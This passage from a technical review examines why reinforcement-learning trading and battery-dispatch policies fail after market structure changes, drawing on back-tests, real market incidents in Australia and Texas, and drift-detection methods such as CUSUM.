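The absolute inputs are the price itself, the hour and the day of the week. A policy given only these inputs can learn fixed thresholds, such as pumping below €40 and releasing above €80. In a week when prices range from €150 to €300, it would empty the reservoir and never refill it, even though unusually large profits were available.

Relative inputs compare the current price with recent ones, for example by counting how many standard deviations it lies above or below the past day's average. These inputs still make sense after prices triple, but they can hide how much a trade is worth. The low price is one standard deviation below the average whether prices alternate between €45 and €55 or between €20 and €80. After energy losses, however, buying at the low price and selling at the high one loses €6.75 per MWh stored in the first case and earns €47 in the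 second.

This explains only part of the relative policy's poor results. Its inputs also included the ratio of the price to its recent average, which does give some information about the size of a trade. Another input was a score like the one the simple rule uses, so the agent could have learned to trade much as the rule does. The agent did worse than the rule even on its own training data, which suggests that the training went badly.

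The forecast inputs come from five models that predict how the price will change over the next 24 hours. Their average error grew from €5.58 per MWh in validation to €15.22 in the test. But the standard deviation of prices grew by almost the same factor, from €27.69 to €72.46, so the forecasts were about as accurate as before relative to how much prices varied. Predicting changes from recent data probably helped the models adjust to a new price level.

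Combining absolute inputs with either of the other kinds gives the agent information on both how large prices are and whether the current price is high for the current period. Using all three kinds almost doubled the test score compared with absolute inputs alone. The choice of inputs can therefore cause much of a policy's failure, and better inputs can prevent some of it without new training data.

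### Why validation gave no warning

Prices in the validation years resembled those in the training years. They averaged €47.84 per MWh, compared with €50.60 in training, and never fell below zero. In the test years they averaged €70.44, were sometimes negative, and exceeded €206 in one hour in twenty. Validation could show whether a policy had merely memorised particular days, and the absolute policy passed that check, scoring higher in validation than in training.

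Validation also ranked some policies in the wrong order. With absolute inputs, the policy scored 15 percentage points higher than with relative and forecast inputs combined in 2010 and 2011, but 13 points lower in the test. A developer could have found the weakness by tripling all validation prices. This would have preserved the ratios between prices and therefore the best schedule, so any drop in the score would have come from the policy.

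The later years were probably harder for other reasons too. The simple rule's score fell by a quarter between validation and test, compared with 63% for the absolute policy and 35% for the policy with all inputs. If the rule's decline reflects the extra difficulty, outdated training accounts for much of the absolute policy's decline but less of the decline for the policy with all inputs. This estimate is rough because the researchers had also fitted the rule to old prices. They did not train an agent on recent years because they wanted to compare inputs under the same conditions.

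### The Nordic zones

The policy with all three kinds of input beat the simple rule in 38 of the 39 other zones. But every policy did poorly in the five Norwegian zones and the two northern Swedish ones, where the policy with all inputs scored between −19% and 16%. In the two southern Swedish zones, it scored 53% and 55%.

Klicks and colleagues explain that prices in the seven weak zones vary less within the day. A plant that loses 28% of its energy can easily lose money when price differences are small. For example, it makes a loss if it buys at €30 and sells at €40. In two of the Norwegian zones, every policy and the simple rule lost money, so an idle plant would have done better. These losses may be small in euros, because they are given as percentages of the best possible profit, which was probably low there.

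### Thin margins in New York

Margins were also thin for the New York battery policy, which almost stopped trading when price differences shrank in the spring of 2020. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* compares it with several non-RL controllers. Two use MPC with the same price forecasts. One includes the $10 wear charge from the learned policy's reward, and the other considers only prices. The table gives the average profit per two-week period after deducting this charge from every controller's earnings.

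| Controller | February–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Energy moved, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with wear charge | $36.77 | $22.94 | 2.7 MWh |
| Learned policy | $30.59 | $18.04 | 2.2 MWh |
| No trading | $0 | $0 | 0 MWh |
| Simple price rule | −$244.98 | −$258.60 | 33.5 MWh |
| MPC without wear charge | −$400.11 | −$685.51 | 77.1 MWh |

Counting wear mattered far more than whether the controller was learned. The largest loss came from a controller that had learned nothing from the training period and was already losing money before the spring, so the change made an existing fault worse. The learned policy and the MPC that counted wear both stayed profitable, and the gap of about $5 between them was smaller than the typical difference between two training runs of the learned policy.

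The learned policy's profit fell by 41% in the spring, and the profit of the MPC with the wear charge fell by 38%. This MPC has no training period that could become outdated, so most of the learned policy's decline probably came from the thinner market.

How much the price-only controller loses depends on the assumed cost of wear. At $10 per MWh, the charge for moving 77 MWh is $771, so before wear charges this controller earned about $86 and the learned policy about $40. It would have earned more than the learned policy if wear had cost less than about 61 cents per MWh. Chen, Kuo and Ou acknowledge that they have not validated the charge against real battery ageing.

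Other comparisons do not give a consistent ranking either. Ju and Crozier (2024), in *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, trained agents for a large Californian battery on about 12 weeks of prices and tested them on the following week. At one location without solar panels, the RL agent earned $101,000 in the winter test, while MPC lost $89,000 because its neural network predicted prices badly. In the summer test, MPC earned $30,000 and the RL agent lost $19,000.

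RL can also fail when prices are easy to plan for. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), a business buys power on a tariff with fixed price bands. MPC came close to the best possible result, but an RL agent left the business €1,284 worse off by the end of the year. The paper suggests that the agent's inputs, reward and training data contributed significantly to this result. A learned policy that does badly in a back-test may therefore have been poor from the start, and its results on the training period can help show whether it was.

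### Solar trading in Denmark and Sweden

The owner of a solar plant usually sells its forecast output a day ahead. If the plant then produces more or less than the owner sold, the owner receives or pays an imbalance price for the difference. The owner can reduce this difference by trading in the intraday market as forecasts improve. In *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading*, Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies to do this for a 10 MW plant in two Danish and two Swedish zones.

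The researchers trained the first policies on data from 2021 and 2022, when average imbalance prices climbed above €200 per MWh during the energy crisis. They tested these policies on the first half of 2023, then moved the training window forward six months at a time until the end of 2024, when prices averaged about €40. Across the four test periods, the policies reduced imbalance costs by an average of €19,900 a year per plant, or 20%, compared with not trading.

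The weakest periods have different explanations. In eastern Denmark, the policy trained on crisis data saved almost nothing in early 2023, and savings grew once the training window included calmer months, as expected if outdated training was the problem. In central Sweden, the policy did worse than not trading in the first half of 2024. After a reform of how the grid buys reserves, buyers' highest bid was for a time above sellers' lowest asking price. The training simulation did not allow for this, so more training in it would not have prepared the policy.

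A second type of learned policy copied the trades that would have been best in hindsight. It did well only in periods that resembled its training data, and its results varied so much that the researchers called it unstable. A rule with no training traded every change in the solar forecast, whatever the price. It saved €29,400 a year on average, more than the RL policies, although its results fluctuated more.

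Abate and colleagues also moved policies between zones without retraining them. A policy trained in western Denmark saved 1.66 times as much in eastern Denmark as the policy trained there. As with the simulated gas plant in SustainGym, training a policy where it will be used did not guarantee the best policy. Policies also worked when moved between the two Swedish zones, but they worked much less well when moved between the two countries, which Abate and colleagues attribute to different market arrangements.

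Some differences between markets can be overcome with little local data. After extra training on 30 days of local data, a policy from eastern Denmark reached 95% of the performance of one trained on 480 days of data from southern Sweden. Baker, Zheng and Xu (2023), in *Transferable Energy Storage Bidder*, moved a battery controller from New York to Queensland with as little as three days of local prices. They retrained only the last layer of its neural network, assuming that the other layers had learned patterns common to both markets.

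### Changing one input at a time

Testing a policy on a different year or market changes many conditions at once. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series in Battery Energy Management* (Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these changes by replacing one data series at a time. Its policies control batteries at industrial sites with solar panels. They learn by imitating an optimiser that has access to future data, rather than by RL. On their own sites, the policies achieved between 62% and 77% of the best possible savings.

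The researchers then substituted another site's electricity use, solar output measured in Helsinki, or German electricity prices from 2021. They tested each replacement at 70%, 100% and 130% of its normal size. The table shows the share of the best possible savings achieved by policies trained at two different sites.

| Replaced series | Policy trained at site 12 | Policy trained at site 10 |
|---|---|---|
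| Electricity prices | 74% to 75% | 54% to 59% |
| Electricity use | 65% to 74% | 16% to 43% |
| Solar output | 62% to 68% | As low as −8% |

New prices did almost no harm. This may still be consistent with the HydroDam results, because the researchers first rescaled the 2021 prices to the range of the old tariff, which removed the change in level that would have harmed the performance of a policy with absolute prices as inputs. Variation in the purchase price also mattered less at these sites. Its standard deviation was only 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, while storing solar power for later use saved about 8 cents before losses, since grid power cost 16.6 cents on average and surplus solar power sold for 8.6 cents.

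Changes in solar output reduced performance the most because solar output determines when there is surplus power to store. The site 10 policy performed worst with reduced solar output, so the experiment is better evidence about an unfamiliar solar pattern than about a rising renewable share.

The training site mattered as much as the type of change. At site 12, the battery charged and discharged often and in varied conditions. At site 10, the business used most of its solar power immediately and the battery was often idle, so a policy trained there had fewer useful examples to learn from. Yin and colleagues recommend training at a site like site 12 if the policy will run elsewhere.

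### News signals in share trading

Adding informative inputs does not always make a policy more robust. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained RL agents to trade 21 large American shares on data from 2023 and 2024. A language model rated each day's news and company filings for, among other things, how positive and how important they were for each share. Some agents also received economic indicators such as interest rates and a measure of expected market volatility.

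The first half of 2025 brought a market shock over tariffs, and the second half was calmer. These are averages over five training runs:

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, first half | Maximum drawdown, first half | Sharpe ratio, second half | Maximum drawdown, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 0.01 | 34.9% | 0.81 | 15.0% |
| Prices and news | −0.41 | 42.1% | 1.00 | 16.3% |
| Prices and economy | −0.01 | 34.8% | 1.10 | 15.3% |
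| All three | −0.27 | 38.7% | 1.04 | 17.3% |

News about individual companies may be a poor guide when a shock moves the whole market. Yang concludes that a signal can predict returns and still fail to help a policy after conditions change. An agent learns how strongly to react to good news, and the reaction it learned can become wrong even if the news ratings stay accurate.

The evidence for this is weak. Results varied so much between training runs that no version did significantly better or worse in the first half than the one using prices alone. Yang chose the language model's instructions because its ratings ranked shares' later returns fairly well in January 2025, but on the same measure the ratings scored slightly below zero in February. The agents may therefore have lost money because the news signals had stopped predicting returns, rather than because they used good signals badly.

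### Many changes in a single history

The prices in a back-test reflect how other people reacted to each change, but they also combine the effects of many changes. The Belgian test years include negative prices, which wind and solar made more common across the region, and the energy crisis of 2021 and 2022, which had other causes. An agent with fixed price thresholds would do poorly when prices rose for any reason, so its poor score does not show that renewables were the cause. The same problem arose in PJM, where gas prices and demand rose along with solar output.

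The Belgian result also combines 14 years into a single figure, total profit divided by the best possible total, so years with large price swings count most. Scores for each year would show whether the absolute policy's performance had already declined before the crisis. If it had, the crisis could not be the only cause.

Testing on 39 other zones provides less evidence than 39 independent tests would, because connected markets often have similar prices. For example, the policy with all inputs scored 55.9% in both Latvia and Lithuania. All the zones also went through the same energy crisis, so the results do not show how the policy would have done without one.

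A good past score can also be luck. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) selected the best of several trading strategies on 400 days of random prices with no pattern to learn. The selected strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.62 on those days and about −1.02 on the next 400, although nothing about the market had changed. HydroDam's absolute policy probably did not score well by luck, because it scored almost as well over three years of training as in validation, and the five training runs gave similar results.

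Researchers may also know the test period before they design a policy. *QuantCortex* (2026), an audit of financial back-tests, explains that independent evidence must come from future data or from a period kept out of development. The HydroDam researchers did not use the test years to select their policies, but when they decided which inputs to compare, they already knew that prices had become higher and more volatile. A developer in 2011 would have had less reason to add relative prices, since absolute inputs alone did well in validation.

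Finally, *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) points out that simple back-tests assume a policy's own trades do not affect prices. This is reasonable for a single 8 MWh reservoir, but not for many plants that follow the same policy, as the simulation of Belgian households showed.

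## What is known from systems in real use

Unlike back-tests, records of real operation include the effect of a policy's own trades on prices and the actions of people who step in when it loses money. No public record shows a learned electricity policy suffering a catastrophic drawdown, but there are records of bad days for automated batteries in Australia and of slow adaptation in Texas. Outside electricity, the property company Zillow in 2021 and several share-trading funds in August 2007 lost large sums while relying on models based on past data.

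### Automated bidding in Australia

Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the east and south of the country, sets a price every five minutes. Participants can replace their bids during the day as conditions change. The number of these rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, mainly because participants adopted automated bidding, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*.

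Bidding can be automated without using a learned policy. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as an algorithm that follows pre-defined instructions or rules with little or no human intervention. Such algorithms make the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable plants. The software company Fluence explains in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) that a human trader often changes a setting and the algorithm then submits the rebid. The software may contain a learned price forecast, an optimiser, fixed rules or all three, and an outsider cannot tell which from the bids.

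The market these programs trade in has changed quickly. The table combines figures from the market operator's release *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (AEMO, 2026) and from *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (Energy-Storage.news, 2026).

| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share | 37.1% | 42.1% |
| Average battery discharge | 162 MW | 476 MW |
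| Gap between selling and buying price | A$342 per MWh | A$51 per MWh |
| Net battery revenue | A$130.5 million | A$57.5 million |

Batteries earned less than half as much while selling almost three times as much energy. Even a perfect policy would have earned less, because new batteries competed for the same price gaps. Galloway's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report* (2026) explains that home batteries and mild weather also lowered evening demand. The capture rate, the share of available revenue that batteries earned, is a better sign of poor decisions. It fell from 52.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 45% in the second, according to Modo Energy's *NEM battery capture rates fall again in Q2 2026* (2026).

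The closest real parallel to a battery that trades on an outdated daily pattern occurred on 17, 25 and 27 May 2026, when the battery fleet as a whole lost money. Modo Energy's *Battery revenues hit a record low in May* (2026) reports that prices on those days were flatter than usual or reversed the normal pattern of cheap middays and expensive evenings. The market's forecasts had predicted lower charging prices and higher evening peaks than occurred. Batteries that relied on those forecasts, or on the usual pattern, did badly.

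These losses were small. The fleet still earned money over the whole month, at an annual rate of A$29,000 per MW, although this was the lowest since Modo Energy's index began in July 2022. Outdated training is only one possible cause, because a program not trained on past data would have made the same mistake if it had followed the official forecast.

### Empty batteries in South Australia

A more dramatic failure followed on 21 and 22 June. The AER's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026) describes a wind lull in which South Australia's wind farms produced an average of 85 MW from a capacity of 2,766 MW. Cold weather raised demand, and network limits restricted imports from neighbouring Victoria.

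Many batteries sold their energy early on the evening of 21 June, at A$300 to A$500 per MWh. The price then jumped to the legal maximum of A$20,300, which forecasts had not predicted. Batteries had offered an average of 759 MW in the hour before the spikes, but between 7.35pm and 8.30pm their offers ranged from 119 to 572 MW as they ran short of charge. They had little chance to recharge from wind overnight. The next morning their offers fell from 326 MW to 1 MW and then to zero, and the price averaged A$20,300 for the half-hour ending at 8am.

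Energy-Storage.news' *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time* (2026) gives estimated results for 15 batteries during the evening's price spikes. Four sold energy at a profit, led by the Mannum battery with A$151,740. Seven were idle and two were offline. The other two, Templers and Lake Bonney, were charging at the maximum price and lost A$35,410 and A$14,160 respectively. Templers had offered 111 MW earlier that evening, so its loss was about A$319 per MW, or roughly four days of revenue at the average May rate.

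Sahand Karimi, whose company OptiGrid sells battery software, offers several explanations for such losses. A program may bid to charge at almost any price to prepare for a later spike, or a battery may still be finishing an earlier charging instruction when the price jumps. Charging may also protect the equipment. Any of these could happen without a learned policy or outdated data.

Whether the event was a structural change is also debatable. Wind lulls recur, but a battery fleet that can influence prices all evening and then run out is new. Most of the cost to owners was missed income, which does not appear as a drawdown. OptiGrid's data show that batteries kept more energy in reserve over the next two days, so either people or software adjusted quickly.

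Some failures in operation have purely technical causes, though someone who saw only the results might blame the forecasts. On 20 April, two Queensland batteries had offered 234 MW of a service that stops the grid's frequency from rising too far. Neither was allowed to provide it because each was selling slightly too much energy, one by 0.57 MW and the other by 0.22 MW. The price of the service reached A$15,800 per MW for five minutes.

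### New rules and falling revenue in Texas

The Texas electricity market changed structurally on 5 December 2025, when ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, introduced a new design that models each battery as a single device. ERCOT's software now chooses energy and reserves together every five minutes and checks whether batteries hold enough charge to deliver.

Day-ahead prices for reserves surged immediately. Gas and other thermal plants offered much more of one reserve product the next day, while batteries did not meaningfully increase their participation until 21 December, according to Ascend Analytics' *After RTC+B*. Thermal plants therefore collected most of the early gains. Battery owners seem to have failed to update old strategies, but they also had a reason for caution, because the new rules required batteries to hold more charge for this product. Ascend Analytics sells bidding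 software, so it has an interest in attributing the delay to outdated strategies.

It also reports that about 50 of some 250 batteries consistently beat its benchmarks. During a winter storm on 26 January 2026, those 50 earned $2,728 per MW, compared with $1,654 for the rest, although both groups entered the storm with similar charge levels. This suggests that decisions mattered, but a group picked for its good results will also include some batteries that did well by chance.

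Over a longer period, revenue fell much further. Enverus' *ERCOT battery profits drop as market saturation reshapes Texas storage* (2025) puts average annual revenue at $149 per kilowatt in 2023 and a projected $17 in 2025. Opportunities to earn revenue also shrank, so this 89% fall does not by itself show that trading policies failed. *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (2026), by the market monitor's director, McDonald, reports that the extra payment ERCOT adds to prices when reserves are short averaged $1.27 per MWh in 2023 and $0.02 in 2025. Modo Energy attributes the decline in revenue to a lack of extreme weather and rapid growth in the number of batteries. Revenue was lower in 2025 even at comparable temperatures, so weather cannot fully explain the decline.

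The growth of batteries has also made forecasting harder for the grid operator, ERCOT. It sometimes orders power plants to run when it expects a shortage, and to do this well it must predict how much charge the batteries will hold. McDonald describes the errors in these predictions as a growing challenge. They result in unnecessary orders or missed shortages, which affect the whole system and so would not appear in any owner's accounts.

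### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from their owners and resold them, relying on forecasts of what each home would sell for some months later. The forecasting models were fitted to past sales, but executives decided how fast the business should grow, so the system as a whole was not a learned policy that chose its own actions.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). House prices had soared during the pandemic, and Zillow had paid more than it could expect to recover. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). Its home-buying division lost $422 million in the third quarter (Inman, 2021).

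People intervened quickly once they had recognised the problem. News that Zillow had paused new offers came on 17 October, and on 2 November the company announced that it would close its home-buying business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). But Zillow already had contracts to buy another 8,200 homes (Fortune, 2021), so stopping could not prevent further losses. A battery owner who switches off a bad policy is less exposed, with at most one charge of energy left to sell.

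The expected loss on Zillow's homes was only 5% to 7%, but the total was large because the company had expanded its purchases just as its forecasts became too high, much like the battery owner who doubles the trade size before prices change. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which is consistent with a model failing in new conditions.

Other causes may have contributed. Zillow first attributed the pause to a shortage of workers to renovate homes, and it also said limited resale capacity had delayed sales. Sellers' choices could have caused losses even in a stable market. Suppose half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The forecasts are right on average, but if only the owners with high offers accept, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. Zillow's published accounts do not separate this effect from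 that of a change in the market.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares using computer models suffered exceptional losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' positions, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple rule of a similar kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The rule is fixed and involves no learning. The funds used more complex models, which their researchers had fitted to past data and their managers supervised.

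The simulated rule lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Funds borrowed money to enlarge such returns. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, an account of $100 would have fallen to about $75 by Thursday evening and recovered to about $93 on Friday. A manager who closed every position on Thursday night would have missed the rebound and been left with about $75.

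Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and that this moved prices against other funds with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which deepened the losses. If so, human intervention was part of the cause. The quick rebound is also evidence against a lasting change in how share prices behave, since an outdated rule would have kept losing money.

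A slower structural change may still have contributed to the crisis. The rule's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that funds responded to shrinking profits by borrowing more. Battery margins in Australia and Texas have fallen in a similar way, but a battery can sell only the energy it has stored, which limits how far its owner can enlarge a position.

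### Why a failed electricity policy might stay hidden

The lack of a documented catastrophe is weak evidence that learned electricity policies are safe, because few failures would become public. California's grid operator removes the names of individual batteries from its market data (ESS News, *Gridmatic study shows big gap in grid-scale battery performance in California*, 2026). In Australia, the public can estimate what a battery earned but can't find out which program made its decisions or when that program was last updated.

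Firms have little reason to fill these gaps. A battery owner who admitted to a large trading loss could worry lenders and help competitors, and a software company that did the same could lose customers. Zillow had to report its losses because they were large and it was a listed company. A utility could absorb a much bigger loss than Templers suffered without reporting it separately.

Human supervision also shortens the record of how a policy performs when left unchanged. If a trader changes the settings after three bad days, the drawdown that the original policy would have had never happens. Real losses may therefore be smaller than those in a year-long back-test without intervention, even if the policy is no better.

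Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known cases. Zillow and the funds of 2007 attracted attention because they lost so much, and a rate would also need a count of the firms that went through similar changes unharmed. The figures for the 15 South Australian batteries are more useful because they include batteries that made money or did nothing, but they cover only one evening and do not separate learned policies from other programs.

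Better records could help identify the causes of losses. According to the AER's bulletin on automated bidding, firms could meet the regulator's record-keeping requirements with logs of the inputs, decision logic and outputs behind each bid. If researchers had these logs and the software, they could rerun a loss-making day with a retrained policy and compare the results. The PJM back-test lacked this comparison.

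## Detecting the change and retraining

A trader who overrules a policy after three bad days is applying a rough test for structural change. Formal tests replace that judgement with a rule chosen in advance. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detecting a change from adapting to it. The policy's owner can respond to a change by limiting the policy or retraining it, and can also retrain on a schedule without waiting for a test to detect a change.

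### What to monitor

Comparing the policy's recent inputs with its training data can miss even a drastic change. Suppose the night price rises from €30 to €60 and the midday price falls from €60 to €30. If the battery still buys at night and sells at midday, it loses €33 a day instead of earning €24. But the average and spread of all prices stay the same, so a test that ignores the time of day won't detect the swap.

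*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) combines three tests because no single one catches every change. The Page–Hinkley test checks for a shift in a variable's average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a change in the shape of its distribution, and the Mahalanobis distance for unusual combinations of variables. The system raises an alarm only when all three tests detect a change. This reduces false alarms, but it would miss the swapped prices, because only the third test could detect a new relation between price and hour. Input monitors can also raise alarms over harmless changes. If every price fell by €20, the inputs would differ from the training data, but the battery would earn slightly more.

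A second signal is the error of a predictive model, such as one that forecasts the evening price from conditions at noon. This error grows if competitors install batteries that lower evening prices, even though conditions at noon look the same. A model that predicts only prices would not detect a change in what an action earns, such as the end of a subsidy.

Developers can also train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Predictions tend to differ on inputs that were rare in training, so a large difference is a sign of unfamiliar conditions. If only the evenings have changed, however, models that predict the evening price from noon data will receive familiar inputs, and all of them will predict the old price, which is now wrong.

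Profit reflects every change that costs money, but only after the loss. A drop in profit could mean that the policy is outdated or that every policy now earns less in that market. Lost opportunities don't show up in profit either. If price swings widened so that a better policy could earn €60 a day, a policy that still earned €24 would seem to be working normally.

Some changes originate outside the market. Wibowo and colleagues include one in which the policy's software rounds its calculations more coarsely than in training, a fault that would not appear in price data.

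### The CUSUM test

A single bad day is weak evidence of change, but a run of them is stronger. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up shortfalls from day to day:

1. Start with S = 0, and choose an allowance k and a threshold h.
2. After each day, replace S with max(0, S + expected profit − observed profit − k).
3. Raise an alarm when S exceeds h.

The allowance k is the daily shortfall that the test tolerates. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so a long run of good days cannot offset later losses.

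Suppose the battery's expected profit is €24 a day, k = 10, h = 100, and profits contain no random noise. If profit suddenly drops to −€32 a day, S rises by 24 + 32 − 10 = 46 a day. It reaches 46, 92 and then 138, so the alarm sounds on day 3, after a loss of €96.

If profit instead declines by €0.20 a day, S stays at zero for the first 50 days because the shortfall does not exceed €10. It then grows by more each day, reaching 99.2 on day 81 and 105.6 on day 82, which triggers the alarm. Profit that day is still €7.60, and the first loss is more than five weeks away.

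A lasting fall from €24 to €15 would never raise an alarm under these settings, because the €9 shortfall is smaller than k. The shortfall would cost the owner €3,285 a year.

The expected profit must also stay fixed for the test to catch a slow decline. If the owner updated it every day to the average profit over the previous 30 days, it would fall along with profit and never be more than €3.10 above it, so S would stay at zero even after the battery began losing money. A sudden fall would still raise the alarm on day 3.

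A moving baseline is useful when the signal drifts for harmless reasons. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applied CUSUM to the prediction error of an RL agent that controlled a simulated walking figure. The error changed while the agent was still learning, so the test compared each value with the 100 before it. When Yang doubled the simulated gravity, the test raised an alarm within 200 to 1,000 time steps in all three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. The test is meant for abrupt changes like this one, and Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

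### False alarms and delay

Real profits vary from day to day, so S sometimes crosses the threshold by chance. The table assumes that daily profits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €40, and keeps k at 10. The figures come from a standard approximation for CUSUM.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a fall to −€32 | Average loss before the alarm |
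|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 days | 2.8 days | €90 |
| 200 | 142 days | 5.0 days | €159 |
| 400 | 5.7 years | 9.3 days | €299 |

At the original threshold, an owner would get a false alarm about once a month and might start ignoring alarms. Raising h to 400 nearly eliminates false alarms but costs about €210 more when a real change occurs. The higher threshold is worthwhile for this battery but would not be for a fund that could go bankrupt within a week.

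As the threshold rises, the detection delay grows roughly in proportion, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. *Trivium* (2026) uses this property in a guarantee for a learning system. If the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, false alarms stay rare and the expected delay is on the order of that logarithm divided by the size of the change. The guarantee therefore applies only to changes above a minimum size, and smaller ones can go unnoticed indefinitely.

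### Tests of detectors on a trained agent

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors of out-of-distribution conditions on a fixed policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of change, each in 20 flights. Every change began at step 166 of 500.

Each detector assigns an abnormality score to every moment. Mittag and colleagues measured how often a moment after the change scored higher than a moment from the same part of an unchanged flight. This fraction is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. They also measured the delay before the alarm, counting a missed change as a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the flight. The table shows four of the nine changes.

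| Change | Best separation | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations jump to a new range | 0.997 | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| Movements suddenly become larger | 0.927 | 297 steps | 27 steps |
| Movements gradually become larger | 0.869 | 326 steps | 81 steps |
| Movements change after one action only | 0.636 | 334 steps | 146 steps |

At least two of the eight detectors caught the jump in observations immediately, but this test was easy because the researchers altered the recorded observations after the flight, moving them far outside their normal range. A new market regime may be much less obvious.

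In the other three rows, the best detector was a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It separated normal from abnormal moments fairly well but rarely raised an alarm in time, because its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal flights. A lower threshold would have raised alarms sooner, but also more false alarms.

On average, CUSUM did no better than chance, with a separation of 0.495. It was not the best detector even for gradual drift, which it seems suited to. This does not contradict Yang's result, because how well CUSUM works depends on which number it accumulates and how that number behaves in normal conditions.

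Mild changes were hard to detect. At the lowest severity, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of abnormal moments would also have flagged 70% of normal ones. At eight times that severity, a threshold set to catch the same share of abnormal moments would have flagged 17% of normal ones.

One detector's scores rose towards the end of every flight, whether or not the flight had changed. It therefore appeared to perform well when Mittag and colleagues compared late moments with early ones (0.901), but its result fell to 0.539 when they compared the same moments in changed and unchanged flights. An electricity monitor calibrated in spring could likewise flag ordinary winter conditions as a change, so its owner should compare each month with the same month in earlier years.

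### Tracking performance over time

Averaging reward over the whole test period can hide a decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three agents with the same average reward, one of which starts best and finishes worst. The paper proposes plotting each agent's reward over time and forecasting the next 100 episodes with a 99% prediction interval, the range that should contain 99% of future results. It calls one agent significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap.

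In tests on Atari video games, random interference sometimes distorted the agents' images. One algorithm was clearly better than another at Pong, but their intervals overlapped at Breakout, so the apparent difference there may not last.

The forecasts use Holt's damped trend method, which continues the recent trend but assumes it will fade. This can be too optimistic. If the battery's daily profit has been falling by €0.20 each day and is now €12, a straight line predicts the first losses after 60 days. If the trend weakens by 2% a day, the central forecast levels off at about €2 and never predicts a loss. Neither forecast could predict a sudden change in market rules.

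When researchers control the timing of a change, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's run with an otherwise identical run without the change. They did this with a team of five agents in PowerGridworld, a power-system simulation. Replacing one or two of the agents with agents trained in another team had little effect, but replacing three sharply reduced the team's reward.

### Inferring the current regime

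An agent can also estimate which regime it is in and adjust its actions without retraining. Suppose a battery's owner believes there is a 5% chance that the battery is in a market where midday power is cheap. If each new day's prices are four times as likely in that market as in the old one, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19 after one day, 16:19 after two and 64:19 after three, which is a probability of 77%.

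In *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026) tested how best to give an agent information about changes it cannot observe directly. Their agents traded an asset whose simulated price kept returning to one of three levels. The level switched at random without the agents' knowledge, and a neural network estimated the probability of each level from recent prices. All five versions of the agent used the same reinforcement learning method, but each received different information in addition to the current price and its holdings.

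| Extra information | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| True current level | 110.17 |
| Estimated probability of each level | 25.65 |
| Internal memory of a network that reads recent prices | 15.70 |
| None | 8.82 |
| Forecast of the next price | 8.69 |

Giving the agent the probabilities almost tripled its reward compared with giving it no extra information, while the forecast added nothing. Even with the best estimate, the agent earned less than a quarter of what it earned when it knew the true level. The advantage also shrank in absolute terms when the price's volatility and speed of return switched at random too, with the agent that had the probabilities earning only 4.52.

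The network's estimates were closest to the exact probabilities when it was given the last 20 prices, and less accurate with 5 or 100. Five prices contain too little information, and with a fixed amount of training the network may not learn to use 100 well.

Macrì and colleagues also ran a test on real prices of Intel shares and a semiconductor fund. They trained on less than a week of data and tested on one day, 5 September 2025. The agent with probabilities made a profit, while another learned agent and two simpler rules lost money. But the average gain per step was only 1.15 times its standard error, so the profit could easily have been luck.

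This approach suits regimes that recur. The network's probabilities add up to 100% across the regimes in the training data, so it has to classify a new regime as one of the old ones, possibly with high confidence. Training the network also requires examples labelled with the true regime, which a simulation provides but a market does not.

### How much history to train on

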